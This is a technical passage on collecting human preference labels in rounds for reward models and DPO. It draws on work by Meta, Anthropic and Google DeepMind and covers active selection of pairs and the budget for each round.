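DPO may need a different mix of old and new labels than a reward model does. Meta trained Llama 3's reward model on all the preference data but used mainly the latest batches for DPO (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). A reward model benefits from training on good and bad answers of every kind. DPO adjusts the probabilities of the particular answers in each pair, and the current model may no longer write the old ones.

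Revising the rubric can make old labels conflict with new ones. Suppose annotators disagree over whether an answer warning that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol is better than one that just suggests asking a pharmacist. The developer then adds a rule to prefer the specific warning. Some older labels may break this rule, and a reward model trained on all the labels would learn a mixture of two standards. To prevent this, the developer can record which version of the rubric each label followed, relabel a sample of old pairs under the new version, and relabel the rest of the affected pairs if many choices change.

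### Weekly batches at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic updated its reward models and policies roughly weekly for about five weeks, collecting 22,000 comparisons on answers from the new policies. Annotators clearly preferred the resulting models to those trained on the earlier data. But the newer models were trained on about 20% more data and with better settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained one policy using about 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's answers, and another using the same number split evenly between the initial model's answers, best-of-N answers and answers from the updated policies. Annotators clearly preferred the second policy.

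This rules out a larger dataset as the explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fresh answers. Two thirds of the mixed dataset came from later in the project, when the group of annotators had changed and, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, had probably improved. Annotators also wrote their own prompts, so the conversations differed. Weekly updates didn't end over-optimisation either, as the gains annotators saw during training still did not match the reward model's predictions.

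Meta collected labels for much longer. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 14 weekly batches of human comparisons, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last and totalled 1.4 million. Reward model accuracy was still rising at the end, but each new batch came to enlarge the dataset by a smaller proportion. The second batch made it four times as large, while the last added only 21%. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of dataset size, a 21% increase adds little.

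Meta used its latest models' answers because it expected a reward model trained on older models' answers to become less accurate. The growth curve doesn't test this, because it tracks accuracy as the data accumulated. Over the 14 weeks, annotators also gained practice, and Meta moved them from simple prompts to harder ones.

The share of pairs with nearly equal answers rose sharply as Meta's policy improved. Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched annotators on 80.7% of pairs where they called one answer "significantly better", but on only 54.7% where the difference was negligible or they were unsure. On a test set split equally between these two kinds of pair, the same reward model would be 68% accurate. If near-ties made up 80% of the set, it would be 60% accurate. Developers who compare accuracy between rounds should therefore do so separately for each strength of preference.

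Meta collected new labels for Llama 3 in six rounds. Annotators compared answers from two different models and could edit the better one to improve it. Meta discarded pairs whose answers were similar in quality, made prompts harder as the model improved, and gave annotators feedback between rounds. It is unclear how much each practice helped, because Meta used them as working practices rather than testing them in experiments. For Llama 2, training the reward model to score answers further apart when annotators had a strong preference raised its accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%. Meta dropped this technique for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the data grew.

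### One large batch or several rounds

The largest gain from fresh collection comes from a simulation at Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters using up to 200,000 prompts. A much larger reward model, trained on real human preferences, played the annotator and gave one label per prompt. They compared four ways of using the labels:

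- One batch: the starting policy writes all the answers.
- Periodic rounds: after every 25,600 labels, they train a new reward model and policy on everything collected so far, and the new policy writes the next answers.
- Continuous updates: the reward model and policy change after every 64 labels.
- Continuous updates with chosen pairs: for each prompt, the annotator sees the pair about which the reward model is most uncertain.

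All three alternatives did much better than the single batch. With continuous updates and chosen pairs, fewer than 20,000 labels matched the win rate from 200,000 in one batch. Comparing one batch with periodic rounds best isolates the effect of fresh answers, because the training method stays the same and a simulated annotator doesn't gain experience. The tenfold reduction in labels also depends on other changes, such as adding a small constant to the training signal, which stopped continuous training from collapsing after a while.

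They also project that a million fresh labels would match a billion collected in one batch. If so, fresh collection would steepen the slope, since the saving in labels would grow from 10-fold to 1,000-fold. The evidence for this is thin. They fitted the win rate with 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b), where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. This formula always approaches 100%, so the fit can't show whether the win rate levels off lower. The billion-label figure also extends the single-batch curve 5,000 times beyond the data. As in the tests by Aouad and colleagues, the same model labelled the pairs and judged the results.

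A smaller experiment found a much smaller benefit. *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (2025) used text people had written online as a guide to what users want. The policy's length-corrected win rate was 35.9% with 60,000 prompts in one batch and 37.5% with the same prompts split over three rounds. The rounds added 13.7, 3.2 and 3.4 points, so the first third of the prompts produced two thirds of the gain. Answers also became much longer.

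Training on a model's own current answers can even work less well than training on older ones. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with two rounds of DPO in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*. In each round, the pairs contained either the model's current answers or answers from an existing public dataset. The same model judge labelled both kinds, so neither annotator practice nor a new rubric could affect the results. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval.

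| Answers used for training | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| One round, existing answers | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| One round, fresh answers | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Two rounds, existing answers | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Existing answers, then fresh ones | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Llama 3 had already been through extensive preference training, and fresh answers of its own helped it from the start. Zephyr did better with existing answers first and its own second. Phi-2 never benefited more from its own answers than from existing ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied answers to learn what people prefer, and benefits from its own once they are good enough. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Answers from a much stronger model worked better than the model's own for a lightly trained Mistral model,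 but worse for models with more training. The paper attributes the worse results to a mismatch with what those models would write.

Developers can recover some of the benefit without buying new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model on the old pairs as the policy changes, giving more weight to answers that the current policy has become more likely to write. This significantly improved results in summarisation and chat. Because the labels stayed the same, the improvement is good evidence that staleness itself harms results. But reweighting can't supply missing answers. In the earlier example, reweighting answers under 120 words couldn't show that annotators dislike padding in 300-word answers.

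*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) finds that a separate reward model accounts for a substantial part of the gap between training on a single batch and training over several rounds. That part may be unrelated to which model's answers annotators see. Ordinary DPO learns only which answer won, whereas a reward model can also estimate how likely it was to win. The paper's method trains the policy on these probabilities.

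### What else improves between rounds

A new round of labelling brings more data, more experienced annotators and perhaps a clearer rubric, as well as fresher answers. More data clearly mattered in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, where using only the freshest labels gave much worse results than using all of them.

The effects of annotator practice and rubric changes are much harder to assess. The recent experiments exclude both because they use simulated annotators, which don't learn. The projects with human annotators include both, but they changed the answers at the same time, so the effects are hard to separate.

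A developer could separate these effects by setting aside 1,000 pairs from the first round, having specialists label them, and mixing them unmarked into later rounds for annotators who haven't seen them. Half of these annotators, chosen at random, would use the original rubric, and the other half would use the new one. Any improvement in the first half's accuracy would come from practice or from changes in who is labelling, and the difference between the halves would measure the effect of the new rubric. Newer answers can't affect either result, because the pairs stay the same.

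### Choosing which pairs to label

Active selection means choosing the pairs whose labels should be most useful. Asghari and colleagues add 100 small networks to their reward model, and each network predicts the chance that one answer beats another. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 answers, and the annotator sees the pair on which the predictions vary most. If all 100 networks predict a near-tie, with a 50% chance of either answer winning, the variance is zero. If half predict 20% and half predict 80%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.09 and a label helps show which half is wrong.

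In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The method ranks "Positive" against "Positive sentiment" as the least useful pair and "positive" against "Neutral" as the most useful. Asghari and colleagues report that choosing pairs this way added a large gain on top of the gain from continuous updating.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random selection with the same number of labels. They used DPO to train policies of up to 7 billion parameters on their own current answers. Their active method chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then pairs of answers with a large gap in implied reward, and took about 20 times as long per update as random selection. It did prevent a loss of accuracy in one small model, Gemma 2B. Under two of the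 judges, that model's average benchmark accuracy fell by about 10 to 12 points with random selection but hardly changed with active selection.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that the best choice of pairs depends on what the labels will train. They chose pairs from the answers of 30 models, had a judge model label them, and trained both a policy and a reward model on each set. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points.

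| Rule for choosing pairs | DPO policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Large predicted gap, with random variation | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen for a large gap produced a better policy than training on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in data was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full dataset. More than half of the policy's advantage over random selection came from AlpacaEval, which uses a model as the judge.

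*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends the opposite, that annotators should label near-ties because these are the most ambiguous. The Bradley-Terry formula gives this some support. If an answer wins with probability p, the information one label gives about the size of the score gap is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an exact tie and 0.10 for a gap of 2 points. But this assumes that annotators' choices follow the formula even when the difference is tiny. It also applies to a reward model, which has to learn the size of the gap, whereas DPO needs a clear example of what to do more often.

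These results are easier to reconcile if developers choose pairs for training the reward model separately from pairs for training the policy. Asghari and colleagues sent uncertain pairs to the annotator to improve the reward model, then trained the policy partly on the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest. The disappointing result from Oh and colleagues may also reflect a narrower choice of answers, since answers from one policy differ less than answers from 30 models. Developers could also use Skywork's method of finding more pairs like those its reward model got wrong, but they would need human-checked labels to identify the errors.

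### When another round stops paying

Each round has fixed costs, such as retraining the models, testing them and updating the guidelines. Suppose a developer has $100,000, each labelled pair costs $1, and the fixed costs are $10,000 per round. The developer can buy 90,000 labels with one round but only 50,000 with five. If a tenfold increase in data adds 4 points, having fewer labels lowers the gain by about 1 point. Five rounds are therefore worthwhile only if fresher answers, annotator practice and a better rubric together add more than that.

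Useful labels cost more as near-ties become more common. If each label costs $1 and a developer discards near-ties, as Meta did for Llama 3, the cost per remaining pair doubles from $1.25 to $2.50 when their share grows from 20% to 60%. A high share of near-ties may mean that the prompts are too easy, the two answers are almost the same, or annotators are missing an error, so it doesn't prove that the policy has learned all it can from annotators. Before it stops collecting labels, a developer can try harder prompts and more varied answers, and ask specialists to check a sample.

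Progress can also end early if the model's answers lose variety. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy give fewer kinds of answer, which leaves annotators with less to compare. Anthropic tried to limit this by collecting answers from several versions of its policy at once. For Llama 2, Meta found that it had to sample with more randomness after reinforcement learning to get the best results from best-of-N. The third version of Llama 2 learned only from the previous version's answers and became worse at writing rhyming poems. *Llama 2* reports that adding the best answers from all the earlier versions corrected this.

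There is no standard number of rounds. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, most methods gained little after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Developers can check whether another round is worthwhile by testing the old and new reward models on held-out pairs from the latest policy. If the new model is clearly more accurate, the old one was out of date or had too little data. If both do equally well, and outside judges see little difference between the last two policies, the next round's budget would probably be better spent on new kinds of prompt or better-informed annotators.
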